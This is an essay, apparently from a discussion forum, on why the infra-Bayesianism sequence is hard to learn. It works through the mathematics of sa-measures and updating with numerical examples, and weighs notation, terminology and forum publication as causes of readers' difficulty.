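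Sets of environments have the same problem of disguised duplicates. Suppose one environment always produces outcome 0 and another always produces outcome 1. Adding a third, which produces outcome 0 after action 0 and outcome 1 after action 1, makes no difference to an agent already considering the other two, because whatever the agent does, the third behaves like one of them. Belief functions therefore replaced sets of environments. A belief function assigns to each policy the set of sa-measures over histories that could result from it.

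With finitely many outcomes, the mathematics is geometry in ordinary space. Shimi points out that if there are n outcomes, an sa-measure is just a point with n + 1 coordinates, and its value is a weighted sum. But an agent that acts for ever has infinitely many possible histories, and defining when two measures are close then requires topology. The usual distance between distributions is too strict. If two distributions over histories agree until some extremely late step and differ completely after it, they are far apart by the usual distance, but an agent that discounts the future should treat them as nearly the same. They are close under the weak topology, which the theory uses. Under this topology, outcomes that are certain to be 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on also approach an outcome that is certain to be 1, which they never do by the usual distance.

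The functional analysis comes in with a duality theorem, and one outcome is again enough to show the idea. Take the a-measures (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Plotted against the utility f, their values are two straight lines, 2f and 0.5f + 0.5. The worst case at each f is the lower line, so it rises from 0 to 2/3 at f = 1/3, and then more gently to 1 at f = 1. This curve is concave, meaning it bends only downwards. The lines determine the curve, and they can be recovered from it as the lines that touch it from above, so the set of a-measures and the curve contain the same information.

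For more outcomes, the curve becomes a concave functional, a rule that takes a whole assignment of utilities and returns one number. By the theorem, infradistributions correspond exactly to the functionals that are concave, normalised and uniformly continuous, and that never fall when utilities rise. A probability distribution also gives such a functional, its ordinary expected value, and the only difference is that this one must be linear. The proof for infinitely many outcomes uses the correspondence between signed measures and continuous linear functionals on the continuous functions, and the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a tool from convex analysis. In the second post of the sequence, the authors promise to explain the functional analysis as they go, but they assume that the reader knows topology and linear algebra.

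The duality also saves work. For example, mixing several hypotheses according to a prior only requires averaging their functionals, whereas with sets it requires choosing one member from each set in every possible way. According to the paper, one of its proofs would be quite difficult with sets but takes a couple of lines with functionals. A reader has to work through several pages to learn the duality, but these shortcuts later make up for some of that effort.

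### An older rule without the new objects

Kosoy herself supplied the best objection to the view that all of this mathematics is necessary. In 2020 the authors listed the extra data in their sets, and the consistent update it makes possible, among innovations they had not found elsewhere. But an older rule, which is equivalent to that update and which she credited under Demski's advertisement, uses neither a-measures nor nonlinear functionals.

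The rule comes from *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993). *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) explains it in terms of acts, which assign a result to every possible state of the world. Suppose an agent learns that event E has happened and has to choose between acts f and g. It picks some act h for the case where E does not happen, then uses its original preferences to compare "f if E, otherwise h" with "g if E, otherwise h". The choice of h can change a maximin agent's decision, but not the decision of an agent that maximises expected utility with one distribution, by what Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle.

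In the coin example, E is heads and h is saying "tails" on tails. The two comparisons are then the first two rows of the table of plans, with worst cases of 0.5 and 0.25. The agent has its answer without any new kind of measure. The infra-Bayesian update has a place for the same h. If E[·] is the worst-case value before the observation and (f, h) means f where the event happened and h elsewhere, the updated value of f is

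$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f,h)] - \mathbb{E}[(0,h)]}{\mathbb{E}[(1,h)] - \mathbb{E}[(0,h)]}.$$

For "tails" in the coin example, this is (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5, as before. The first term in the numerator is the older rule, and the rest of the formula renormalises it.

According to Pires, however, Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for assuming that the best possible result would have followed if E had not happened, rather than setting h to whatever the agent had planned. This suits a pessimistic agent because it treats E as a disappointment. It amounts to keeping only the distributions that gave E the highest probability, and updating those. Both environments in the coin example gave heads the same probability, so both would stay and the agent would again be indifferent between its answers. Kosoy is right that the 1993 paper contains the consistent rule, but that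 rule is one of a family, and Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a different one.

An example from *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) illustrates the difference. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. The agent's credal set puts the probability of black at 1/3 and the probability of red anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12. The agent can bet on black or on red, and a correct bet pays 1. In one version, a yellow ball pays nothing, so the worst-case expected payoffs are 1/3 for black and 1/4 for red, and the agent plans to bet on black. In the other version, a yellow ball pays 1 whichever bet the agent makes, so the worst-case expected payoffs are 7/12 for black and 2/3 for red, and the agent plans to bet on red.

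Then the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution separately, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. The worst-case probability is now 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so the agent bets on black in both versions and breaks its plan in the second. If it assumes that yellow would have paid the best prize, it bets on red in both versions and breaks its plan in the first. Only an agent that remembers what yellow would have paid in each version keeps both plans. With a-measures, it would do so by pairing each measure with 0 in the first version and with the probability of yellow in the second.

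Hanany and Klibanoff solve the problem differently, using only sets of probabilities. Their agent updates only some of its distributions, and which ones depends on the options it had and the plan it chose. After the update, its probabilities of black could range from 1/2 to 4/7 in the version where yellow pays nothing, and from 4/9 to 1/2 in the other. Both ranges include 1/2, so a single distribution would barely suffice for both versions. But when Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option that hedges between the colours, the ranges no longer overlap, so the agent's updated beliefs must differ between the versions.

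They also show that there are few alternatives. Many of the stronger definitions of dynamic consistency rule out every update rule for maximin preferences. Earlier work had achieved consistency only for a narrow class of these preferences, or only for certain events. As recently as 2021, an economist wrote that there is "no obvious way" to update a set of beliefs (Kovach, 2021).

So the forum authors did not invent the underlying problem, and three quite different solutions all make the agent's choice after an observation depend on something besides the observation and the agent's original set. But the research record is weaker evidence about how hard the mathematics is to read, because readers may need only minutes to understand a rule that took years to find. The urn example, for instance, requires only fractions.

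### Which parts a correct account could leave out

A reader could avoid nearly all of this by giving up dynamic consistency. Pires defends the rule of updating every distribution, arguing that a cautious agent would not reject a distribution unless it was sure the distribution was false. The commenter who proposed paying 0.1 for "heads" asked why the agent's past self should be right and its present self wrong. Another commenter thought that a limited agent might not need to remove every inconsistency, since the usual arguments for consistency involve someone exploiting the agent by repeatedly returning it to much the same situation.

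One author answered that a Bayesian could ask the same question about Bayes' theorem, and that consistency matters whenever an agent can bind its later self. It also matters for learning theory, because a performance guarantee compares the agent's results with what was achievable from the start, so an algorithm built to meet the guarantee should keep that viewpoint. The author granted that an agent might sometimes have good reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier. These arguments make consistency a reasonable goal for the theory, but the resulting difficulty is intrinsic only for readers who share the goal.

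If they do, they can't avoid the dependence on the other branch, but they can avoid a-measures, because the 1993 rule gets the same choices by going back to whole plans. An agent that uses that rule has to keep its entire original set and its plan for every branch, and consult them at each step. An a-measure condenses the relevant part of both into a measure and a number, which the agent can carry forward and update again. The older rule is simpler for working out what the agent should do after one coin toss, but the a-measure isn't difficult, and it is probably worth learning for a reader who wants to follow an agent through a thousand observations.

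The case that sa-measures are unavoidable is weaker. Appel and Kosoy write that negative measures "only show up in intermediate steps, not final results". They give each hypothesis one standard form and make the duality work neatly. When a reader of the second post asked why it didn't use a-measures from the start, Appel replied that this might be possible with a different kind of completion, but that normalisation would then have to change too. He recalled that he and Kosoy had changed their minds about three times over which completion to use. Any account of the full duality needs some such device, but they evidently had a choice about which one, and a reader who only wants the update rule can do without it.

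One of the technical conditions, that the minimal points lie in a bounded region, is also optional. The second post describes it as convenient but not essential. Shimi admitted that he didn't know exactly where it mattered, and asked his readers to accept it as a mathematical simplification. Some of the effort he attributed to the theory's complexity therefore went into a condition that the basic definition of an infradistribution doesn't need.

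Topology is harder to leave out. Finite sets of outcomes are enough to explain the update, the upper completion and the duality, and Shimi himself used them to get back to linear algebra. But the theory is meant to prove what an agent will achieve in the long run, and if the agent's life has no fixed end, the set of histories is infinite. Here the complaint about sheer complexity seems right. A better writer could postpone the topology or explain more clearly why it is needed, but could not prove the general theorems without it. How far a simpler account can go also depends on how much of the theory needs full infradistributions, rather than crisp ones, which come from a credal set alone.

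Later work by the same researchers suggests that even some of the remaining complexity came from writing the theory up early. To handle problems in which something predicts the agent's policy, the sequence uses the "Nirvana trick". The trick replaces the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, each with a different prediction built in, and gives the agent an enormous reward if it ever acts against the prediction. The worst case is then never an environment with a wrong prediction, so the agent behaves as if the predictor were always right. The first version doesn't quite work. One repair makes the reward infinite, which covers more problems but makes the mathematics uglier. Another makes the reward 1 forever after, which is neater but covers fewer problems.

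In 2020 this trick looked like one more layer for readers to learn. One of the authors later wrote that it had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly once the mathematics is in its most elegant form. The problem it solves is no easier, but readers of the original sequence had to learn the trick before the authors knew why it worked.

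## The view that terminology, notation and missing examples are to blame

Some readers got stuck on the notation rather than the mathematics. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the third post of the original sequence, Definition 20 contains the expression h π(h) N, with some extra labels on the π. It means a history h, then the action the policy π takes after h, then Nirvana, the observation that brings an enormous reward. A commenter asked what N was and whether π(h) was a single action, then remembered that N was Nirvana. The post's notation list has no entry for N.

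The same commenter suspected a mistake in a sentence about translating between "pseudocausal/acausal and causal/surcausal" hypotheses. The sentence seems to be right, since pseudocausal hypotheses translate into causal ones and acausal hypotheses into surcausal ones. But four names that differ only in their prefixes are easy to mix up, even for someone who has read as far as Theorem 3.2.

Better writing could remove difficulties like these without changing any of the results. If they made people give up, the theory itself may be much easier than people think.

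### Coined terms

In the second post, *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, Appel explained that others had already studied both sets of distributions, under the name of imprecise probability, and nonlinear expectations. He and Kosoy found this out only after arriving at the same ideas independently, and they kept the vocabulary they had already developed.

| Term in the posts | Nearest established term | Where the match is inexact |
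|---|---|---|
| Infradistribution | Lower expectation, or lower prevision | A lower prevision always values a certain 0.5 at 0.5. An infradistribution may value it higher. |
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | The worst cases are the same, but the infradistribution also contains every point that upper completion adds. |
| Murphy | Adversary, or "nature" in game theory | Murphy has no aims and is only a name for taking the minimum. The minimum applies within each hypothesis, not across the prior. |
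| A-measure | Measure | An a-measure has an extra number for the utility secured elsewhere. |
| Infrakernel | Markov kernel | A Markov kernel gives one distribution for each input, and an infrakernel gives an infradistribution. |
| Belief function | None in common use | The established meaning of the same words is different. |

Walley's theory of imprecise probability is built on lower previsions. The lower prevision of a gamble is roughly the highest price a cautious person would pay for it. A reader who knows this already understands most of what an infradistribution is, but the second post never mentions lower previsions.

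The unfamiliar names also keep newcomers from finding help. The reader who searched for videos about inframeasure theory and found none would probably have found more by searching for "imprecise probability". The same reader never found out what an inframeasure was, which is surprisingly hard to learn from the second post. The word is in the post's title, but it has no entry in the notation list and isn't defined until Definition 7, where an inframeasure is a set of sa-measures that meets all the conditions for an infradistribution except normalisation.

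The term "crisp" is a better choice than it looks, but the explanation is in a comment that few readers of the sequence will have seen. A crisp infradistribution guarantees the agent some minimum expected utility if the true distribution is in its set of distributions, and guarantees nothing otherwise. With other infradistributions, the minimum varies with the true distribution, as if a distribution could partly belong to the set.

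The new objects needed new names. Calling an infradistribution a lower prevision would have been wrong, because the difference in the first row of the table makes consistent updating possible. The prefix "infra-" is also systematic. Diffractor and Vanessa explain that it marks the counterpart of a familiar concept, so a reader who knows what a Markov kernel is can guess what an infrakernel is. These reasons justify most of the terms in the table, but not "belief function".

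### Two meanings of "belief function"

In Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory, a belief function gives each event a number that measures how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain. There is a 0.7 chance that the forecaster has reliable information and a 0.3 chance that the forecast means nothing. The belief in rain is then 0.7 and the belief in a dry day is 0. The remaining 0.3 supports neither. In terms of credal sets, the probability of rain is between 0.7 and 1.

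In the infra-Bayesian sequence, a belief function takes a policy and returns a set of a-measures over the histories that could result. The policy may be partial, leaving the agent's action open in some situations. So a belief function in the established sense is much closer to the sequence's infradistribution than to its belief function.

The context doesn't help a specialist notice the difference, because *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, an article about the established kind, has almost the same title as the third post and covers similar ideas. The article separates information that comes with probabilities from information that doesn't, just as an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses but no probabilities within each one. In the rain example, there is a probability that the forecaster is reliable, but none for what the weather does if the forecast means nothing.

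The sequence also changes one of its definitions. In the introduction, the sets contain sa-measures. In the third post, published a day later, they contain a-measures, because a negative measure on an infinite reward would give a value of minus infinity. The third post gives this reason, and it is a good one, but a careful reader still has to revise a definition they have just learned.

The clash probably did not stop many of the people who complained in public, since none of them claimed to know imprecise probability. It is more likely to mislead the specialists who could otherwise have read the posts most easily.

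### Infra-, ultra- and supra-

Before 2020 Kosoy had written about "incomplete models". She and Appel then announced that their new sequence superseded those posts, and "infra-" became the standard prefix. In November 2021 they switched to "ultra-" for their work on physicalism, where the agent minimises a loss instead of maximising a utility, so its worst case is the highest expected loss. They call the switch "a purely notational choice", and Appel wrote most of the proofs in the old form before converting them.

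The conversion is short. The new basic object is a contribution, a measure m whose total is at most 1. If f is the utility of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is 1 − f, and

$$1 - m(1-f) = m(f) + \bigl(1 - m(1)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the value of an a-measure whose extra number is 1 − m(1), the amount by which the contribution's total falls short of 1. For example, if the total is 0.8 and every outcome has a utility of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.4. The a-measure has the value 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is 1 − 0.4.

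The 2021 objects cover only a-measures whose two parts add up to 1, so they are a special case of the older objects, with a change of sign. Kosoy and Appel call a suitable set of contributions a homogenous ultracontribution (HUC), and a normalised one a homogenous ultradistribution (HUD). In the older vocabulary, a HUD is a cohomogenous infradistribution.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction by Brittany Gelb that the authors now recommend, still uses losses but adds a third prefix, "supra-". It uses the term "crisp supra-MDPs" for a generalisation of Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting in a changing world, but keeps "infra-" for kernels and regret.

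| | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | infra- | ultra- | supra-, with some infra- |
| Scale | Utility | Loss | Loss |
| Worst case | Minimum | Maximum | Maximum |
| Basic object | A-measure or sa-measure | Contribution | Distribution or contribution |
| Sets of these | Infradistribution | HUC or HUD | Credal set or supracontribution |

Some symbols and words also changed meaning. In 2020, □X was the set of all infradistributions over X. In *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra*, which belongs to Gelb's introduction, it is the set of credal sets over X. The same page has a "crisp causal law", which maps a policy to a credal set over histories, much as a belief function once did. "Fuzzy" originally described an observation whose probability depended on the outcome. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, it describes models that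 are not crisp. The post interprets the missing part of a contribution as the probability of a logical contradiction, whereas the corresponding number in the a-measures of 2020 was the utility secured on another branch.

Anyone who knows the theory can convert all this easily, as Appel did with his proofs, but a newcomer first has to find out that it needs converting. Someone who learns the theory from Gelb and then goes back to the original sequence for a theorem has to turn maxima into minima and causal laws into belief functions, and notice that a theorem about □X is no longer about credal sets. Kosoy and Appel anticipated the problem in 2021 and included a section for lost readers, which lists the old counterparts of the new terms.

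The renaming can't explain the early complaints, however. The readers who gave up on the August 2020 posts met only the infra- vocabulary.

### One definition, symbol by symbol

The second post opens with a list of 30 notation entries, and Appel advises readers to keep a copy of it open in a second browser tab. The third post adds 31 more, with a warning that many of them won't make sense yet. According to the post, all the earlier notation still applies, but h, which was a function giving expected values, is now a history. Even within the second post, g is either a map between two spaces or the utility in the cases that didn't happen, and λ is either the size of a measure or a way of writing functions. Appel leaves readers to work out from context which is meant.

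Readers who want to know how an infra-Bayesian agent learns from an observation have to wait until Definition 11. Before it come nine other definitions (Appel later deleted Definition 1), twelve propositions, five theorems and the seven conditions for an infradistribution. A formula for the same update appears slightly earlier, in terms of functionals, but still after most of this material. Definition 11 says that each pair (m, b) in the set H changes as follows:

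$$(m,b)\mapsto \frac{1}{P^g_H(L)}\Bigl(m\cdot L,\;\; b+m(0\star_L g)-\mathbb{E}_H(0\star_L g)\Bigr)$$

The agent then takes the closure and the upper completion of the result, where needed.

A reader of the third post wanted to see something like this worked out with numbers. The reader described estimating a train's position from noisy measurements, with three normal distributions as the possible beliefs, and asked if the agent would update a measure for each one. They also asked for a worked update with a concrete prior and observation, or at least a toy problem to try. The answer was that an infra-Bayesian update is not the same as updating every distribution in the set, and that updating a crisp infradistribution generally gives one that is not crisp. This was correct and addressed the central issue, but it did not include a numerical example.

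A smaller version of the train problem shows what the answer meant. The train is either north or south of a station, and a sensor either pings or stays silent. The agent's credal set consists of two distributions and all their mixtures. The sensor pings, but if it had stayed silent, the agent would have earned 0.5 wherever the train was.

| Symbol | Meaning | First distribution | Second distribution |
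|---|---|---|---|
| m | Measure before the update | Ping and north 0.5, ping and south 0.2, silence 0.3 | Ping and north 0.1, ping and south 0.2, silence 0.7 |
| b | Utility already secured | 0 | 0 |
| L | Chance of the observation in each case | 1 for the ping cases, 0 for silence | The same |
| m · L | What is left of m | North 0.5, south 0.2 | North 0.1, south 0.2 |
| g | Utility without the observation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
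| 0 ⋆ g | Zero after a ping, g after silence | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |
| m(0 ⋆ g) | Expected value of the line above | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| E(0 ⋆ g) | The lower of those two values | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| P | What is at stake after a ping | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result | The new pair | North 1, south 0.4, secured 0 | North 0.2, south 0.4, secured 0.4 |

Only P takes a second step to calculate. If the agent were certain to earn 1 after a ping, its total would be 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 under the first distribution and 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 under the second, so the worst case would be 0.65. If it were certain to earn nothing after a ping, the worst case would be 0.15. P is the difference between these two worst cases, 0.5, and every number in the last row of the table has been divided by it.

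Neither of the new pairs is a probability distribution. The first has a total measure of 1.4, and the second has 0.6 with another 0.4 secured. An option that pays 0.5 regardless of where the train is would be worth 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 under the first pair and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.7 under the second. Under any credal set, a certain 0.5 is worth 0.5, not 0.7, so the updated infradistribution isn't crisp, which matches the answer.

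This is good evidence that the presentation causes difficulty, because the formula looks forbidding but the arithmetic is easy. But the reader also misunderstood what the agent updates. Clearer symbols alone would not have corrected that, though a worked example might have, since it gives the secured utility its own row.

### The examples that the posts contain

The posts have examples. The first post, the introduction, uses a coin toss to show why an agent must remember the utility it secured on the other branch, which is the main motivation for sa-measures. So the complaint that nobody explains why the new objects exist is unfair to that post. Diffractor and Vanessa also list their goals for the theory in it, and later refer back to the list when they meet one.

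The second post has no numerical example of an infradistribution or an update, and readers can't look these up elsewhere. It does give examples of established concepts that are explained in other sources. It illustrates compact metric spaces with the surface of a sphere and the colour space of a mantis shrimp, and Markov kernels with how house sizes depend on income. Appel suggests sketching two sets on paper and working out their 50/50 mixture, which is a good exercise but comes without an answer.

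Several of the examples in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* work very well. The ninth condition on a hypothesis, Hausdorff continuity, says that

$$\pi_{pa}\mapsto (pr^{\infty,\pi_{pa}}_*)^{-1}\bigl(\Theta(\pi_{pa})\cap NF\cap\{\le\odot\}\bigr)$$

is continuous. The post then describes a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor Omega fills a box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. The condition allows an Omega that looks at the next 100 rounds. It forbids an Omega that fills the box only if the player will take that box alone in every round for ever, because then a change of plan in the distant future would have a large effect now. A reader who skipped the formula and read only this example would understand the condition quite well.

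The order of the material makes such examples less useful than they could be. The post defines causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses before it gives the case that shows why the distinction matters, though it could give the case first without losing anything. In this case, Omega puts $100 in a transparent box if it predicts that the player, on seeing the box full, would take only that box. Another box holds $1. Suppose the environment has the prediction "always takes both" built into it and Omega never makes mistakes. The $100 box is then empty, and the player takes both boxes and gets $1. A player who would have left the $1 on seeing a full box never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong, so Nirvana never comes. If Omega has a small chance of error, the player does get that chance, and the Nirvana trick works. Pseudocausal hypotheses cover problems where Omega can make mistakes,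 and acausal hypotheses can also cover problems where it never does.

The reader with the train problem first wrote that the definitions were hard to navigate without "much of a sense for" where they were heading. A co-author replied that much of the formal overhead in that post would probably become more elegant later, and then explained the aim in plain terms: if the environment has a certain property that the agent can learn, the agent will eventually do at least as well as knowledge of that property could guarantee. The reader found this explanation helpful.

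Another reader got a full numerical example, but only in the comments on the second post, after trying to apply the update rule to Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and takes them to the city only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. The reader thought that once the hitchhiker was in the city, the environment where the driver predicts they won't pay had become impossible, and wondered if it should count as infinite reward.

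One of the authors answered that the update doesn't work this way, because outcomes that did not happen turn into secured utility, which here is the 0 that comes from dying in the desert. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time, arriving and paying is worth 0.4, and arriving without paying is worth 0.5. Someone who will pay can expect 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and someone who won't can expect 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The author also worked the problem out with the Nirvana trick. The worst case for someone who pays is then the lower of 0.396 and 0.01 times the value of Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 100, the worst case is still 0.396. If it is worth 1, the worst case drops to 0.01, barely above the 0.005 for not paying, and a slightly different problem could make the agent choose wrongly.

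The reader knew the notation well enough to write out the update rule, but misunderstood what it meant until someone gave a numerical example. Examples may therefore matter more than notation. They also take time to write, and in August 2020 Kosoy and Appel were still finding new results.

### Proofs in separate posts

Kosoy and Appel put the proofs for the second and third posts into five separate posts and told readers that the proofs were hard. For the third post, they added that reading the proofs was "inessential". The proofs for *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* are also in separate posts, and *LBIT Proofs 7* covers Propositions 48 to 52.

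The main posts usually give a statement in symbols and then describe it in words. Sometimes they add a short proof or check, as when the second post proves in one line that upper completion doesn't change any worst case, and checks that the new update gives the ordinary Bayesian answer for a single distribution. For the theorem that every point in a closed set lies above a minimal point, the post says only that the proof uses the axiom of choice.

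Separation has a cost when the proof is short and would have explained the result. Proposition 12 says that it makes no difference if an agent first mixes its hypotheses and then translates the outcomes, or the other way round. The agent might have several hypotheses about the weather, for example, and want to translate them into hypotheses about whether a match will take place. This is the proof that takes only a couple of lines with functionals, but Appel leaves those lines out of the post. If the functionals are hᵢ with prior weights ζᵢ, the translation is g and the utility is f, they come to

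$$\Bigl(\sum_i \zeta_i h_i\Bigr)(f\circ g)=\sum_i \zeta_i\, h_i(f\circ g).$$

The left side mixes first and the right side translates first, and they are equal by the definition of a mixture.

The post treats its version of Bayes' theorem, Theorem 6, in the same way. This is the rule that reweights each hypothesis by how much is at stake under it. If f ⋆ g is f where the observation came and g elsewhere, the updated value of f under the whole prior is

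$$\frac{\sum_i \zeta_i\,\bigl[h_i(f\star g)-h_i(0\star g)\bigr]}{\sum_i \zeta_i\,\bigl[h_i(1\star g)-h_i(0\star g)\bigr]}.$$

Each bracket in the denominator is Pᵢ, the amount at stake under hypothesis i. Each bracket in the numerator is Pᵢ times the updated value of f under that hypothesis. So the result is the average of the updated values, weighted by ζᵢPᵢ. A reader who saw this short argument would understand where the weights come from.

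Still, keeping the proofs separate spares most readers a lot of reading. Judging by reading times, the five proof posts are almost twice as long as the three main posts of August 2020 combined, and including them would have made the main posts far more intimidating. Gelb's introduction, which is meant for learners, also keeps its proofs on a separate page, even short ones such as the three-sentence proof that a credal set always contains a worst case. So the separation itself probably didn't put people off, although a few short proofs in the main posts would have helped.

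### The authors' own standards

The later note about obsolete notation and pedagogy, at the top of the introduction, is a limited concession to this view. Notation can become obsolete because its creators later switched to another, and a research report can be competently written without being optimised for teaching. The note also says that the sequence contains some results that "are not covered anywhere else", so some readers still have to learn the obsolete notation.

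In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a page of her brief posts on LessWrong, Kosoy argues that writing meant to inform should be "skimming friendly", because readers have little time and need to decide what deserves a closer look. She says writers should put the overall picture and the conclusions first, and should never leave readers unsure for long about where the text is going. She adds that the statement of a theorem should avoid terms whose definitions are hidden elsewhere in the text.

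The introduction to the sequence meets this standard fairly well, with a summary at the top, clear sections and an account of what the later posts will do. The second and third posts do much worse. Nobody could skim to Definition 11 and understand it, because it depends on Definitions 9 and 10 and several entries in the notation list. The reader who could not tell where the definitions were heading was describing the fault that Kosoy warns against. But Appel typed up the sequence, and Kosoy's standard is very demanding for mathematics, where long chains of definitions are normal and every theorem about infradistributions can't be expected to repeat all seven conditions.

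Some presentational problems had already been fixed in the posts that readers found so hard. Alex Mennen commented on drafts, and Diffractor and Vanessa credit him with making the sequence much easier to understand. Two other people helped with the editing. Appel later rewrote the explanation of updating in the second post because the original had "too many moving parts".

One problem that remained is the sign convention for signed measures. Textbooks split a signed measure into a positive part minus a negative part, with both parts written as positive amounts. Appel wrote the negative part as a negative amount and added it. The difference affects the definition of an sa-measure, which requires b + m⁻(1) to be at least 0. For example, the pair (m, b) = (−1, 0) has one unit of negative measure and nothing to compensate for it. The sum is −1 under Appel's convention, so the pair correctly fails.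 A reader who uses the textbook convention gets +1, so the pair passes, and Proposition 1, which implies that no sa-measure has a negative value, looks false.

A commenter said they were "really confused" by a definition together with Proposition 1. Appel replied that he should probably change the signs to match the usual convention. He hadn't yet done so because he would also have had to change the proofs, and the forum's editor was extremely slow on pages that long.

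## The view that forum publication and an unclear benefit put readers off

The forum's slow editor discouraged Appel from fixing a sign convention. Publishing on the forum may explain much more of the difficulty, because researchers who post there can skip work that a journal, a publisher or a university course would normally require. Some readers might have managed the mathematics but stopped because they did not see enough benefit in trying.

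### Original research in a series of posts

The reader who commented on Demski's advertisement and gave up after four posts had at first thought the posts described an established theory, and had looked for a textbook and conference talks about it. Diffractor and Vanessa call infra-Bayesianism "a new approach" in the opening line of the introduction, but people often reach a later post through a search or a link and never see the introduction.

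A referee would probably have asked for a self-contained statement of the main result. The summary at the top of the introduction names the problem and several possible applications but states no theorem. A referee who knew decision theory might also have pointed out Gilboa and Schmeidler's update rule, which Kosoy credited in a comment under the job advertisement, where few people would look.

A footnote to the same comment announced one of the theory's more concrete results, Kosoy's algorithm for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it has to learn. The agent's shortfall is measured against what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. With Kosoy's algorithm, the total shortfall over n rounds grows roughly like √n, or like log n if the best option is clearly ahead of the others. After 10,000 rounds, √n is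 100 and log n is about 9, so the average shortfall per round becomes very small. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) still described Kosoy's bandit paper as unpublished, and her thesis on the subject did not appear until May 2024.

Some corrections are also in comments. Kosoy once wrote that she leaned towards not expecting agents to succeed in a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box and a perfect predictor. Her spouse then noticed that this was wrong for the agents in her theory of physicalism, and she corrected it in a later comment. Readers have to find both statements to learn her considered view.

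### The chat group, the exercises and the textbook

The group read-through that Appel and Kosoy offered in 2020 took place on a chat server, so later readers of the posts would not have found its questions and answers there. *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the page for an online meeting about Kosoy's first podcast interview, does list the questions and confusions that came up, including one about the equivalent ways to view an infradistribution. A reply to the group explained that an agent's own behaviour can be a source of Knightian uncertainty, because the agent tracks only some features of the world and the ones it ignores depend on what it did earlier. The reply added that a generalisation of Markov decision processes makes this precise, but that this work was unpublished.

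Appel described the exercises as a textbook's exercise section, containing everything a reader needs to reinvent a good part of the theory. He thought people would learn more from them than from "slogging through the old posts". But they were not public, so he had to keep sending people the link. He wanted to release them but was unsure whether to publish everything at once or one set at a time with a group working through each, which would have given him the feedback he lacked. The first part came out in September 2022. As of May 2026, LessWrong's list of posts on the theory has no second part.

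That list has no textbook either, though Demski's advertisement had mentioned one in March 2022. By February 2023, Matolcsi had heard from Kosoy that someone was working on a more readable version of the sequence, which might be out in a few months. He advised everyone who still wanted to learn the theory to wait for it. The closest thing published since then is Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts that starts with the motivation and ordinary reinforcement learning before generalising them. Its first part came out in May 2025, more than two years after Matolcsi's advice.

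### The remedies that readers proposed

A commenter on Demski's advertisement made the sharpest criticism of the format and suggested a wiki. They argued that teaching is easier to divide among people than research, but that a series of posts is hard to improve bit by bit. With a wiki, people could contribute without understanding the whole theory, and good answers from the comments could be added directly to the text. Others suggested remedies that one person could carry out.

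The two wiki pages on the theory are both very short. The text of LessWrong's page was last edited the day after the advertisement went up. The entry on nLab, a wiki mainly for category theory and related mathematics, is a few sentences long and was last revised in May 2023. Most of the other proposals led to something more substantial.

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| A wiki | Two very short pages |
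| A list of common questions | None in LessWrong's list |
| A self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages | Several attempts, including an 18-minute post by Thomas Larsen in May 2022 |
| A recorded talk | A video series for beginners in September 2022 and lectures by Kosoy in October 2024 |
| Something based on examples | An introduction with exercises in September 2023 |
| A prize | A contest in March 2023 |
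| A textbook and exercise sheet | The first part of the exercises |

*An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023), by a user called CarolusRenniusVitellius, includes exercises and is aimed at the level of a high-school class in probability. The user was still writing the answers and decided to post it "80%-baked rather than never". Other people could have finished it if it had been on a wiki.

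A good explanation was hard to get, even with a prize. One commenter on the advertisement had doubted that anyone would take on such a long project for a chance of winning, especially if the judging was subjective. Another thought that a few tasks of 100 hours each might require $50,000 to $100,000. When John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in game-theory terms, others added $980. No entry did exactly what he asked, but he awarded 75% of the pool, or $1,110, for a non-technical explanation by Matolcsi.

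Different people answered the proposals, but mostly with separate introductions, so a newcomer still had to choose between them.

### What the forum made possible

Forum publication also had advantages for this theory. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that she posts more or less all of her work on the Alignment Forum, and invited listeners to email her with questions or ideas for working together. She also said that she starts with the simplest model in which she can prove something non-trivial, then tries to remove its assumptions one at a time. This method produces many versions that she expects to replace. If she had waited for a referee to approve each one, other people would have seen the ideas much later.

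Readers could also question the authors directly. Shimi thanked both authors for "going above and beyond" in answering his questions, and the reader who misapplied the update rule to Parfit's hitchhiker got a full worked solution. Readers of a journal article can write to its authors too, but other readers don't see the reply.

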